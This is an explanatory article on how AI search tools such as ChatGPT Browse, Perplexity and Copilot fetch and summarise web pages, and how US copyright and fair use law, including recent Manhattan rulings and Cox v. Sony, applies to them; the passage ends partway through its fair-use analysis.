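# Quoting and Attributing Web Sources in AI Search Answers under US Fair Use Law

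## How an AI search answer is made and what copyright law asks about it

An AI search answer is a reply to a question that a language model, a program trained to produce prose, writes using web pages fetched for that question. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Overviews work this way, and they usually name and link the pages they used. An ordinary search engine lists links with a line or two of text under each, whereas these tools answer the question directly, and the reader may never open the source pages.

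Many publishers object that AI search companies copy their work without permission or payment. The US Copyright Act lets authors control the copying of their wording but not of the facts they report. The companies mainly defend themselves by claiming fair use, which under section 107 of the Act excuses some copying without permission. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on whether fair use covers answers that a model writes from fetched pages, with links back to those pages.

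### One question, step by step

The fullest public description of how an AI search answer is made comes from a defendant, OpenAI. In September 2026 it asked a court to rule in its favour against The New York Times and four other news publishers. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Browse, the service that lets ChatGPT consult the web, using the example of a user who types "when does MoMA open today", meaning the Museum of Modern Art in New York. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, gives the middle steps in its report on the filing.

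1. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a search query and adds context: "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". Nobody's article is copied yet. Harder questions can take several queries. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page, a researcher asks about cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8; ChatGPT searches for the field in general, looks over the results, and then searches for one drug candidate by name.
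2. The query goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links and snippets, short extracts from each page. The snippets are the first copies of publishers' text to reach OpenAI. Bing can supply them only because Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, copied the pages earlier to build an index, so an older copy already sits with Microsoft.
3. The model decides from the links and snippets which pages look relevant. For the museum question that would presumably be MoMA's own visitor page. This step involves no new copying.
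4. ChatGPT requests the chosen pages from the websites that host them. OpenAI's computers now hold the text that each site sent back, which may be an entire article.
5. Browse picks out a limited excerpt of relevant information from each page, and the excerpt goes into the model's prompt, the text the model works from when it writes. This is a further copy, and the user does not see it.
6. The model combines facts from several excerpts into an answer with links to the sources. OpenAI says that the model limits how many words from any single source can appear. Any of the publisher's wording that does come through is a copy on the user's screen.

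Steps 2 to 5 are what engineers call retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG); Microsoft, Google and the suing publishers also say "grounding".

OpenAI says that in over 96 per cent of the instances in which the publishers allege an infringing copy by Browse, it had received only a Bing snippet and never contacted the publisher's site. That percentage counts each copy equally, although one fetched article can contain more of a publisher's text than dozens of snippets.

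Under the Copyright Act, each of these is a "copy" only if the work stays in some medium for "more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court found no copy in a cable company's buffer that held each piece of a programme for no more than 1.2 seconds. Text in a prompt has to stay there at least while the model writes, and probably longer if the user asks a follow-up. OpenAI defends Browse on the separate grounds of fair use and implied permission. In *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (2026), the law professor Robert Diab concludes from the companies' public explanations that these systems generally make some intermediate copy, even when they fetch a page live and do not keep it.

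### Where the other products differ

Google's AI Overviews draw on its existing Search index. Google tells website owners that its systems retrieve pages from the index, review the information in them and show clickable links to supporting pages. The model also issues several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might set off searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Google's guide doesn't describe a live visit to the site when a user asks a question. On that description, Google copied the full page earlier, when it crawled the site, and now makes further use of the stored copy. A publisher that has long welcomed Google's crawler for ordinary search traffic may see the use of its pages in AI answers very differently.

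Microsoft describes a similar process for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of its assistant. Copilot generates a query of a few words, sends it to Bing and composes its answer from the information Bing returns. It shows the user the exact queries and the sites. Microsoft runs the crawler, the index and the assistant, whereas in the ChatGPT example Microsoft provided the index and OpenAI produced the answer.

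Perplexity, an AI search start-up, has published documents that make it harder to tell how its product works. The company describes a real-time search of the internet, followed by a summary with numbered citations. An older help page also describes a crawler, PerplexityBot, that indexes the text of pages as other search engines do. If a site blocks the crawler, Perplexity may still index the domain, the headline and a short factual summary. In blog posts that Diab quotes, the company instead emphasizes agents that fetch a page only when a person asks for something specific and do not store what they find. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the product, so a court would need to know which part handled a given article.

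### Retrieval and training

Training happens before any of this. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), written for a parallel case brought by book authors, describes the stages. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly by scraping the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and gives each a number. The model then repeatedly computes relationships among the tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it can produce sensible text on new subjects. Published training sets for leading models grew from 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024, so a single news article is a tiny fraction of the total.

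In retrieval, the software picks an individual article because it bears on the user's question, and the model's parameters don't change. The article may be one the model never trained on, since training data ends at a cutoff date. OpenAI built Browse to get past that cutoff. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) reports that at a January 2025 hearing, a lawyer for the New York Daily News called the result "free riding" because readers could get a version of the newspaper's story from ChatGPT without visiting its site.

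A single copy of a web page can serve both search and training. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search (OAI-SearchBot) and training (GPTBot), and a site can admit one and refuse the other. If a site admits both, OpenAI says it may use one crawl for both purposes. The two uses remain legally separate. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court looked at the specific use the copyright owner challenged and explained that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not for another.

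A ruling on training does not settle whether retrieval is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Neither case dealt with a system that fetches an article and answers from it. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing copies of their books, and in *Kadrey* nobody could get Meta's model to produce more than about fifty words of a plaintiff's book. The Times also objects that the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that the models' output competed with their products, as reported in Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI itself treats Browse as copying separate from training and defends it separately. In both defenses it argues that news articles are published and mostly factual, and a judge who accepted that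 for training would probably accept it for retrieval. The arguments about purpose and lost readers have to be made separately for retrieval.

### The order of the questions

According to PPC Land, the Browse record includes a real exchange from 26 September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Suppose ChatGPT fetched a newspaper's storm report to answer the question, and the newspaper sued.

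The newspaper must first show that it owns a protected work. A written news report nearly always qualifies, because copyright requires only a little originality. Bare data may not qualify. OpenAI points out that the millions of articles in its case include sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.

The next issue is copying of protected expression, meaning the reporter's particular wording, selection and arrangement. The fetched page and the finished answer need separate treatment. If the answer gives only the expected hour and place of landfall in new words, it takes facts, which nobody owns. But the copy that OpenAI's computers made at step 4 may still contain the whole report, including its description of the evacuation and its quotations from residents, so an answer that copies no protected expression does not by itself defeat the claim. Diab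 thinks a tool could avoid infringement altogether if it met three conditions: it would fetch only factual information, make no temporary copy of a substantial part of the work, and write a summary not substantially similar to the original. Diab thinks most summaries probably fail the condition on temporary copies.

The newspaper must also show who did the copying, which could be the company that runs the assistant, the company that runs the search index, or the user who typed the question.

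A court considers defences only after that. The main one is fair use, and the other that matters for AI search is an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from the website owner's conduct. Fair use can excuse the copy at step 4 but not a long verbatim passage at step 6, or the reverse, at least in principle. US courts have often accepted intermediate copying where the public never received a substantial part of the protected text, and OpenAI bases its defence of Browse on those cases.

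### Section 107

The statute provides that "the fair use of a copyrighted work" for purposes "such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching", scholarship or research "is not an infringement of copyright". The words "such as" make these examples and not a closed list, so an AI company does not have to fit its product under one of them. Nor does a purpose on the list guarantee success. To decide whether a use is fair "in any particular case", the court must consider factors that "shall include" these four:

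1. "the purpose and character of the use", including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, that is, whether it has a different purpose or character from the original.
2. "the nature of the copyrighted work". Copying from published factual writing is easier to excuse than copying from fiction or from unpublished work.
3. "the amount and substantiality of the portion used", measured against the work as a whole. A short passage can count heavily if it is the heart of the piece.
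4. how the copying affects the work's "potential market" or its value. The concern is mainly with copies that people use in place of the original.

Section 107 does not mention crediting or linking to a source, either in its list of purposes or in its four factors. A source link can therefore help a defendant only if it bears on one of the factors or if a judge chooses to consider it as an additional circumstance.

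In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of a Roy Orbison song, the Supreme Court told judges to explore all four fair use factors and weigh the results together in light of copyright's purposes, so the outcome doesn't depend on how many factors favor each side. The finding on one factor can also change how much another matters. Microsoft, for instance, argues that the nature of the books and the amount copied count for little in its case because training is so transformative. If a court rejected that premise, those two factors would matter more.

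*Campbell* also confirmed that fair use is an affirmative defence. Once the publisher has proved ownership and copying, the AI company has to prove that the copying was fair, so gaps in the evidence count against the company. This matters most for the fourth factor, where both sides have hired economists to argue about lost traffic. PPC Land reports that the publishers want the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft prove the absence of harm to existing and potential markets. The 2021 Warhol decision by the federal appeals court in New York supports the publishers, because it placed the ultimate burden on the user of the work. OpenAI objects that the publishers' experts have no traffic analysis of their own, but this objection is weaker if the publishers never had to supply one. OpenAI also offers a study by its own economist, who found no effect of ChatGPT on visits to the publishers' sites.

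Most disputes over AI search answers are before the federal court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. That court must follow the decisions of the Second Circuit, which hears its appeals, but not the California rulings on training. The Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) that Google could scan whole books to make them searchable and show users snippets from them, and both sides must now address that decision.

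## When an answer copies protected wording, and who made the copy

Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts. OpenAI therefore argues in court that news publishers cannot stop it from telling users that Gustavo Dudamel has become music director of the New York Philharmonic, and that the effort of reporting a fact does not give anyone a monopoly on it.

### Facts and the words that carry them

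The leading case is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published a directory of its customers, and Feist copied more than a thousand of the listings into a larger regional directory. Although Rural had done all the work of collecting the listings, the Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names and numbers are facts and listing them alphabetically takes no creativity. The Court rejected the idea that labour alone earns a copyright. Under the ruling, copyright still protects an original selection or arrangement of facts, and the words an author puts around them.

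The Second Circuit applied this to news in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline Business Data* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of stories from Japanese business newspapers. Many were close to straight translations, and the court held that those infringed. It cleared an abstract that gave the same facts "in a different arrangement, with a different sentence structure and different phrasing". It also cleared one that took about a fifth of its source article, but declined to make a fifth a safe limit, because infringement also depends on which words the copyist took.

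A hurricane report might say, "By dusk the marina was a parking lot for pickup trucks, and nobody on the dock still pretended the storm would turn." If an AI search answer said that by evening people at the marina expected a direct hit, it would take only a fact. But it could instead say that by nightfall the marina had become a lot full of pickups and no one at the dock kept up the pretence that the hurricane would veer away. Most of the words are different, but the image, order and tone are still the reporter's. Reworking one sentence this way probably wouldn't infringe, but reworking a whole article probably would. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) notes that a retrieval system does not necessarily avoid infringement by swapping each word for a synonym.

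An answer that passes this test needs no fair use defence because it does not infringe. The publisher also still has to prove that the answer is substantially similar to protected parts of the article.

The fetched copy is a separate matter because it may contain the whole article. OpenAI argues that copying a page to extract its facts is fair use. It relies on cases in which courts excused the copying of a protected work because the unprotected material the copyist wanted was embedded in it.

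### Three Manhattan rulings on summaries

In three recent decisions, judges in the Manhattan federal court compared model-written summaries with their sources. All three decisions were on motions to dismiss claims, so the judges assumed the factual allegations were true and decided only whether a jury could find for the plaintiffs.

| Judge and date | Source text | Model's text | What the two had in common | Result |
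|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein, April 2025 | Articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting | ChatGPT and Copilot summaries, mostly bullet points | Facts | Claim dismissed |
| Stein, October 2025 | George R. R. Martin's novels | ChatGPT plot summaries, one of them under 580 words | Plot, characters and setting | Claim proceeds |
| McMahon, November 2025 | Articles from 14 news and magazine publishers | Answers from Cohere's Command models | Sentences and whole paragraphs | Claim proceeds |

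The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its complaint distinguished passages that the chatbots had reproduced word for word from what it called "abridgments", and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss only the claim over abridgments. Judge Sidney Stein found the term somewhat opaque and took it to mean detailed summaries (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

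Stein applied the Second Circuit's test for works that mix protected and unprotected elements, in which a "more discerning" observer compares the two texts and disregards whatever copyright does not cover. He looked at theme, sequence, pace, setting and the overall feel of the texts. He found that the summaries presented facts from the articles in bullet points or short paragraphs and differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure". He concluded that the texts were not substantially similar as a matter of law, so no jury needed to decide the question, and he dismissed the claim for good.

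Six months later OpenAI made a similar request in a case brought by book authors, and Stein refused it. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that his opinion reproduced ChatGPT's summaries of Martin's work. He found that one of them conveyed the tone and feel of the original "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes". The summaries left out many plot twists, but he saw them as attempts to condense the central protected elements of the books. He said he would have reached the same result under the ordinary test, which does not filter out unprotected elements.

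Judge Stein's decision was also limited. He relied on two outputs and described most of the others as significantly less detailed, according to a passage quoted in *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. He left fair use for later.

In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag calls the October decision an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction. He compares ChatGPT's summary, which is under 580 words, with works that infringed in earlier cases, including a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* and, in *Colting*, children's books that retold famous novels. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes him saying it is "a bit of an understatement"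 to call the summary less detailed than those works. Sag argues that if ChatGPT's summary infringes, so do countless plot summaries on Wikipedia.

Stein left fair use undecided, which answers part of this, because Wikipedia could raise that defence and would have a good case for it as a free, noncommercial encyclopedia. But Sag objects that a person who briefly says what happens in a novel should not need a defence at all. *Great Disappearance Acts* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that an idea becomes expression at some point as an author works it out in more detail. For example, a feud between noble families is an idea, but it has become expression once the author has worked it out as a chain of particular betrayals by particular people. Nobody has found a way to say exactly where that change happens.

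Cohere, a Canadian company, sells its Command models mainly to businesses, and Command can fetch web pages to answer questions about current events. Judge Colleen McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, considered 75 sample outputs that publishers suing Cohere had attached to their complaint. According to the publishers, 50 contained verbatim copying and 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. When an investigator typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

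Cohere argued that its summaries restated facts from the articles in new sentences, and that any copying of expression was minimal. It read *Nihon* to mean that copying a fifth of an article is generally safe and copying well over half usually is not. McMahon answered that the *Nihon* judges had expressly declined to set such a rule. She agreed that Cohere may republish those facts, but found that the examples went well beyond facts and raised a question for a jury.

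### Whether the three rulings fit together

Most of the difference comes from the source texts. A reporter who uncovers a fact does not own it, so the Center has little left to claim once a summary has changed the wording and order. Martin invented his characters and plots, and a summary can copy them even in new sentences. Stein drew this distinction in October, when OpenAI compared its summaries of novels to the news summaries he had cleared in April. Cohere's outputs allegedly kept the publishers' own words, which copyright protects even when they report facts.

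Stein's treatment of length is harder to explain. In April, he gave a difference in length as one of his reasons for finding no similarity. *A Game of Thrones* has roughly 300,000 words, so a summary of under 580 words differs in length from its source far more than any news summary could. Stein's answer has to be that a short summary can keep plot and character but not a reporter's prose. Sag would reply that a summary that short keeps only the idea of the story.

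Diab also found that two of the summaries in the Center's examples contained lengthy verbatim extracts. In October, Stein held that a few similar outputs were enough for a claim to avoid dismissal, and on that approach the two extracts might have saved the Center's claim too. His April opinion does not discuss the extracts, perhaps because he thought they belonged with the Center's separate claim over word-for-word copying, which OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss.

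McMahon did not have to decide whether a news summary in truly different words can infringe, because she relied on examples that were nearly identical to the articles. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) suggests that Cohere may have been talking only about its rephrased summaries, and that the judge did not read the motion that way. The April ruling is therefore the closest of the three to what AI search tools usually produce from news. Diab saw no obvious difference in form between the Center's summaries and those that Perplexity or ChatGPT writes today.

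In his April ruling, Stein dismissed the publishers' claim over the summaries in one exhibit after comparing them with the articles. A different set of answers would need its own comparison. OpenAI reads the ruling more broadly, telling Stein that he has already rejected the publishers' claim that its models infringe by summarizing facts.

Under these rulings, a short answer that combines facts from several news pages is fairly safe, partly because mixing sources tends to break up any one reporter's arrangement. An answer that follows a single magazine feature from start to finish, keeping its scenes in order and only lightly rewording its imagery, carries much more legal risk. No judge in the three cases ruled on an answer of that sort by itself, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges.

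### Why publishers can seldom protect the news itself

Because copyright doesn't protect facts, news organizations have tried another kind of claim, known as "hot news." It comes from *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, International News Service copied Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions in the east and wired the news to its own customers, some of whom could print it as early as the AP's members. The Supreme Court agreed that nobody can copyright the news, but it ruled for the AP because a competitor may not take news that another agency has paid to gather and sell it as its own while it is fresh. OpenAI cites the decision to support the point that facts are free to use, though the party that copied the facts lost.

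Later law has left very little of the claim. It now rests on state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), which concerned pagers that relayed live basketball scores, the Second Circuit preserved a narrow exception. Stein's April 2025 opinion lists what a publisher must show at a minimum:

- the information has value because it is timely;
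- the defendant is free-riding on the publisher's work;
- the free-riding threatens the very existence of the publisher's product.

The basketball league lost its case. The banks also lost in *Barclays Capital v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), where they sued a website for publishing their stock recommendations to its readers. The Second Circuit found no free-riding because the site credited each recommendation to the bank that made it.

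Stein used that reasoning against The New York Times and a group of newspapers led by the New York Daily News. Many of the prompts in their complaints asked a chatbot for a named article, and most of the outputs repeated the title. He held that nobody could mistake such text for the company's own reporting. Other prompts quoted part of an article and got back more of it, but the publishers had not claimed this happened while the news was fresh. The Times also complained about product recommendations from Wirecutter, its review site. Stein answered that these were not urgent news and that ChatGPT had credited them to Wirecutter. He thought the companies might well have benefited from the recommendations without paying for the work, and harmed the Times in doing so, but he said this was a matter for copyright law.

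Naming the source makes a hot news claim very hard to bring. A publisher would have a stronger claim if an answer revealed its exclusive story within minutes and credited nobody. Even then, the publisher would have to show a threat to the existence of its product, which would be hard for a large newspaper with growing revenue.

### Who made the copy

A person who copies protected work infringes directly, even without knowing it was protected. Someone who only helps another person infringe is liable under narrower rules. AI search companies therefore have a reason to argue that the user, by typing a question, made any copy that appears in the answer.

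CNN has sued Perplexity over the use of its stories, videos and images. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that Perplexity has asked a New York federal judge to substantially narrow the case, arguing that it cannot be liable for automated responses to user prompts.

The closest support is another holding in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, the 2008 decision about a cable company's buffer. The company also let customers record programmes on its central computers. The Second Circuit asked whose deliberate act produced each recording. It held that the customer made the recording by choosing a programme and pressing a button, while the company only owned the machine that carried out the request.

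Much of this does not carry over to an AI search answer. The cable customer picked the programme, but a person who asks when a hurricane will make landfall does not pick an article. Perplexity's software chooses the pages, selects the relevant passages and composes the sentences. The judges in *Cartoon Network* contrasted the recording service with video on demand, where the cable company selects the programmes on offer. An AI search tool looks more like video on demand. Perplexity can answer that no employee makes these choices and that its system does nothing until a person asks. That argument is stronger when the user pastes in a link and asks for the text of that article.

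Stein made a related point in April 2025, while considering whether OpenAI had helped its users infringe. A maker of video recorders sells the means of copying and has no further contact with the buyer, whereas OpenAI, on the publishers' account, has a continuing relationship with its users and supplies the works as well. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Court To Deny Cohere's Motion To Dismiss Copyright Case* quotes the publishers in that case as saying "there is nothing remarkable about copying articles off the internet". They argue that Cohere is simply a company that republishes articles, and that automation doesn't change this.

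The argument about automated responses is weakest for copies the user never sees. A crawler that fills a search index copies the page before anyone asks a question, so no user can have caused that copy. The copy fetched to write an answer is somewhat closer to the user's request, but the user asked for information, and the company's system selected and downloaded the article. Cohere's "Under the Hood" panel also lets users open full copies of the fetched documents Command relied on, which the publishers say include their paywalled articles. Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the direct claim over summaries but not the direct claims over full copies.

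### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

Until 2026, a publisher that lost the argument over who made the copy could still bring a strong claim against the AI company for contributory infringement, which means responsibility for an infringement that someone else commits. In the Second Circuit, a company was liable if it materially contributed to the infringement and knew, or had reason to know, about it. McMahon applied that standard to Cohere in November 2025. She found the publishers' allegations sufficient because they said they had put copyright notices on their articles, told Cohere's crawlers to stay away and sent a letter demanding that it stop.

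In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider whose subscribers shared pirated music. The Supreme Court ruled for the provider and ended liability based on knowledge and assistance. Microsoft (2026), in a motion in the book authors' case, quotes the holding that a service provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing either inducement, where the provider actively encourages infringement through specific acts, or a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

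Stein applied *Cox* on 6 August 2026. According to Microsoft, he dismissed the claims of the Times and the Daily News group that rested on material contribution to users' infringement. He also refused to let them add inducement or tailored-service theories against Microsoft, reasoning that they could have pleaded those theories from the start and that allowing them now would mean reopening evidence-gathering on Microsoft's intent. Both groups then dropped their contributory claims against Microsoft. The book authors kept theirs, pointing to the "bespoke" supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI. On 4 September Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss that claim too, arguing that a computer tailored to training models is not tailored to infringement, since it could equally train on licensed or public-domain books.

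By the same logic, an AI search tool will hardly ever count as a service tailored to infringement, because it always has noninfringing uses, such as looking up a museum's opening hours. The remaining theory is inducement. McMahon accepted an inducement claim against Cohere, which advertised Command as a way to get the latest news and ran an online demo with a request to summarize technology news already filled in. Cohere replied that offering to keep people up to date does not encourage them to infringe. McMahon thought this missed the publishers' point that Cohere had programmed Command to deliver copies of their articles. She wrote before *Cox*, and a judge today might well demand clearer encouragement than an advertisement for news. The allegation about programming could still support the direct claim, because it suggests that the copying was Cohere's own act.

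Publishers can also claim indirect responsibility through vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can control an infringement and profits directly from it, regardless of its knowledge or intent. McMahon let this claim proceed along with the others, according to *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The publishers must still prove that users infringed, and their examples came from their own investigators. Cohere objected that the investigators had broken its terms of service to obtain them. McMahon found that irrelevant at this stage, since outsiders cannot see what ordinary users receive.

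*Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial* predicts that the objection will matter more at summary judgment or trial, when judges look at evidence instead of allegations. The judge in a British case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, gave less weight to examples that investigators had produced than to infringement in normal use. OpenAI already makes a similar argument. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. The search did not cover close paraphrase.

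Perplexity has combined these arguments in its defence against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company moved to dismiss the contributory claims under *Cox*, as well as the vicarious claims. Perplexity also challenged the direct claims, arguing that the newspapers had shown no infringing output for "nearly every asserted copyright". Diab had predicted before this that a motion to dismiss would probably fail, because substantial copying in even a few summaries would be enough to send the case to trial.

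Perplexity may still have a point about the size of the case, because copyright protects each article separately, and copying a paragraph from one does not prove that Perplexity copied another. The newspapers could avoid this problem by suing over the fetched copies, which exist regardless of what the answer contains. The evidence for those copies would be in Perplexity's own records. OpenAI's figures for Browse suggest that such records can be detailed enough to show, for each copy, whether a company received a search snippet or requested the page itself.

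## Whether answering a question is a different purpose from publishing the source

An AI company that defends a copy as fair use usually starts with the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. The companies say that a newspaper publishes a storm report for people to read, while their software fetches it to look something up. Publishers say that the newspaper and the software are both telling people about the storm. Judges choose between these descriptions by asking whether the use is transformative. Each side can cite older cases about search engines and news-monitoring services.

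### What makes a use transformative

Pierre Leval, then a trial judge in Manhattan, introduced the term "transformative" in a 1990 law review article, and the Supreme Court adopted it four years later in *Campbell*. A transformative use "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character", and does not merely take the place of the original. The rap group 2 Live Crew had a claim to fair use because it was mocking Orbison's song and had to borrow from the song to do so. The Court considered the claim much weaker when someone borrows to get attention or to avoid the work of making something new. It added that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

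Many lower courts then treated almost any new meaning or message as transformative, until the Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later made a set of portraits from her picture. When Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of them to Condé Nast for a magazine cover and collected $10,000, while Goldsmith received nothing. The Foundation argued that Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Court looked instead at the licence to the magazine, where the print served the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, illustrating a story about Prince. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarizes the rule, the first factor will often weigh against fair use when a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one, unless the copyist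 has some other justification.

The *Warhol* majority explained that a distinct purpose can justify copying because such a use adds to public knowledge without replacing the original. Need can also justify copying when the copyist could not reasonably achieve the new purpose any other way.

The majority was also protecting the author's right to control derivative works, which are new works based on an existing one. The Copyright Act's list of these includes an "abridgment" and a "condensation", so an answer is not transformative merely because it is shorter than the article. This helps a publisher only if the answer contains some of the article's protected expression, because a list of bare facts is not a derivative work.

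The Second Circuit applied *Warhol* in *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025). Jana Romanova had photographed a woman with her pet snakes and licensed the picture to *National Geographic*. Amilus, a company that sold subscriptions to its website, ran the picture without permission in a piece about the popularity of pet photographs. The trial judge dismissed Romanova's claim, reasoning that she had wanted to show the woman's closeness to her snakes while Amilus wanted to report a trend. Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion reversing that ruling. He wrote that a different message did not justify taking the picture, because otherwise a website could use any photograph without permission to illustrate a new point.

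He then reviewed earlier cases to see what had justified the copying in each. Some copyists were commenting on the original. Others had, in words that OpenAI now quotes in its defence, "rendered a valuable service to the public" without giving the public access to the copy. After *Romanova*, an AI search company has to explain why its software needed a copy of the publisher's article, and the answer's different tone or format does not count as an explanation.

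### Search tools that won

The cases that favour AI search companies begin with *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003). Arriba, an early image search engine, had copied 35 photographs by Leslie Kelly, who photographed the American West. Its crawler downloaded the full-size files, made thumbnails from them and then deleted the full-size copies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly took photographs for people to look at, while Arriba used the thumbnails to help people find pictures. The thumbnails were also no replacement for the photographs, because they lost sharpness when enlarged.

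The same court went further in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). Perfect 10 sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models, and Google's image search displayed thumbnails of copies that other websites had posted without permission. The court called Google's use "highly transformative" because a search engine turns an image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information". Perfect 10 also sold small pictures for mobile phones, which the free thumbnails might have replaced. The court gave this little weight because nobody had shown that any user had downloaded a thumbnail for use on a phone.

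The leading cases in New York are about books. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of universities had built a digital library from scans of more than ten million volumes. Unless the copyright owner had agreed to more, a search for a word showed only the page numbers where it appeared and how often it appeared on each. The Second Circuit called this "a quintessentially transformative use". The library also gave the full text to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. The court did not consider that transformative, because those readers used the books as any reader would, but it found the first factor satisfied anyway because Congress had endorsed the purpose of giving blind people access. A use can therefore succeed on the first factor without being transformative, though Congress has not similarly endorsed commercial news answers.

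Leval also wrote *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 decision that both sides in the OpenAI case must address. Google had borrowed more than 20 million books from libraries and scanned them whole, without asking the authors whose books were still in copyright. Anyone could search the collection for free and see which books contained a phrase and how often. Google also showed a few snippets from each book, under strict limits, and offered links to sellers and libraries. Leval held that the search function was transformative because it gave the public "information about Plaintiffs' books", and that the snippets added to that purpose. In his example, someone looking for books on Einstein's theories finds one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, and a snippet can show that Einstein is the author's cat.

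Leval did not think that the money Google made from its wider business outweighed such a different purpose. But he wrote at the start of the opinion that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". A company that does more with the books than Google did cannot assume that it would also have won.

### Services that delivered the content

Two New York decisions went against companies that also had a search function. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Meltwater monitored the news for corporate and government clients. Its software crawled news websites for articles containing keywords each client had chosen. For each match, the client received a report with the headline, a link, the opening of the story and a passage around the keyword. Meltwater told Judge Denise Cote that it was a search engine.

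Cote rejected the comparison, partly because Meltwater's clients clicked through to the AP stories in the case only 0.08 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent for Google News users. The two groups differ somewhat, since a press officer checking for mentions of a client may never have wanted the whole story. But Cote counted that against Meltwater, because its clients were paying for the clippings themselves. She also held that using an algorithm to scrape articles does not by itself make the copying transformative. The companies settled before the Second Circuit could review her decision, so other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

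The Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), but its analysis of the first factor was more favorable to fair use than that outcome suggests. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made searchable text from the captions. Clients paid $500 a month to search for a term, see when it was mentioned on air, and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox challenged the clips but not the text search.

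The majority thought the clips were somewhat transformative because clients could isolate the few minutes they needed from a large volume of broadcasts. It compared this with *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Betamax case, in which the Supreme Court allowed people to record programmes at home and watch them later. Judge Lewis Kaplan, the third member of the panel, refused to join that part of the opinion. The first factor favoured TVEyes only slightly, and TVEyes lost the case because it gave clients nearly everything they wanted from Fox's broadcasts and kept the money Fox could have earned by licensing clips.

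The Second Circuit has since limited the convenience argument. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a nonprofit library scanned printed books and lent out the scans, claiming to keep no more copies in circulation than it had on its shelves. The library argued that technology made its lending more efficient. The court held that the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' books, which was to let people read the works.

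### Where an AI search answer falls

The tools described earlier in the OpenAI and Google documents resemble the services that won in several ways. They copy pages in bulk or on demand without showing users the copies. They also cover the open web rather than one owner's catalogue, link to their sources, and help people deal with more material than anyone could read.

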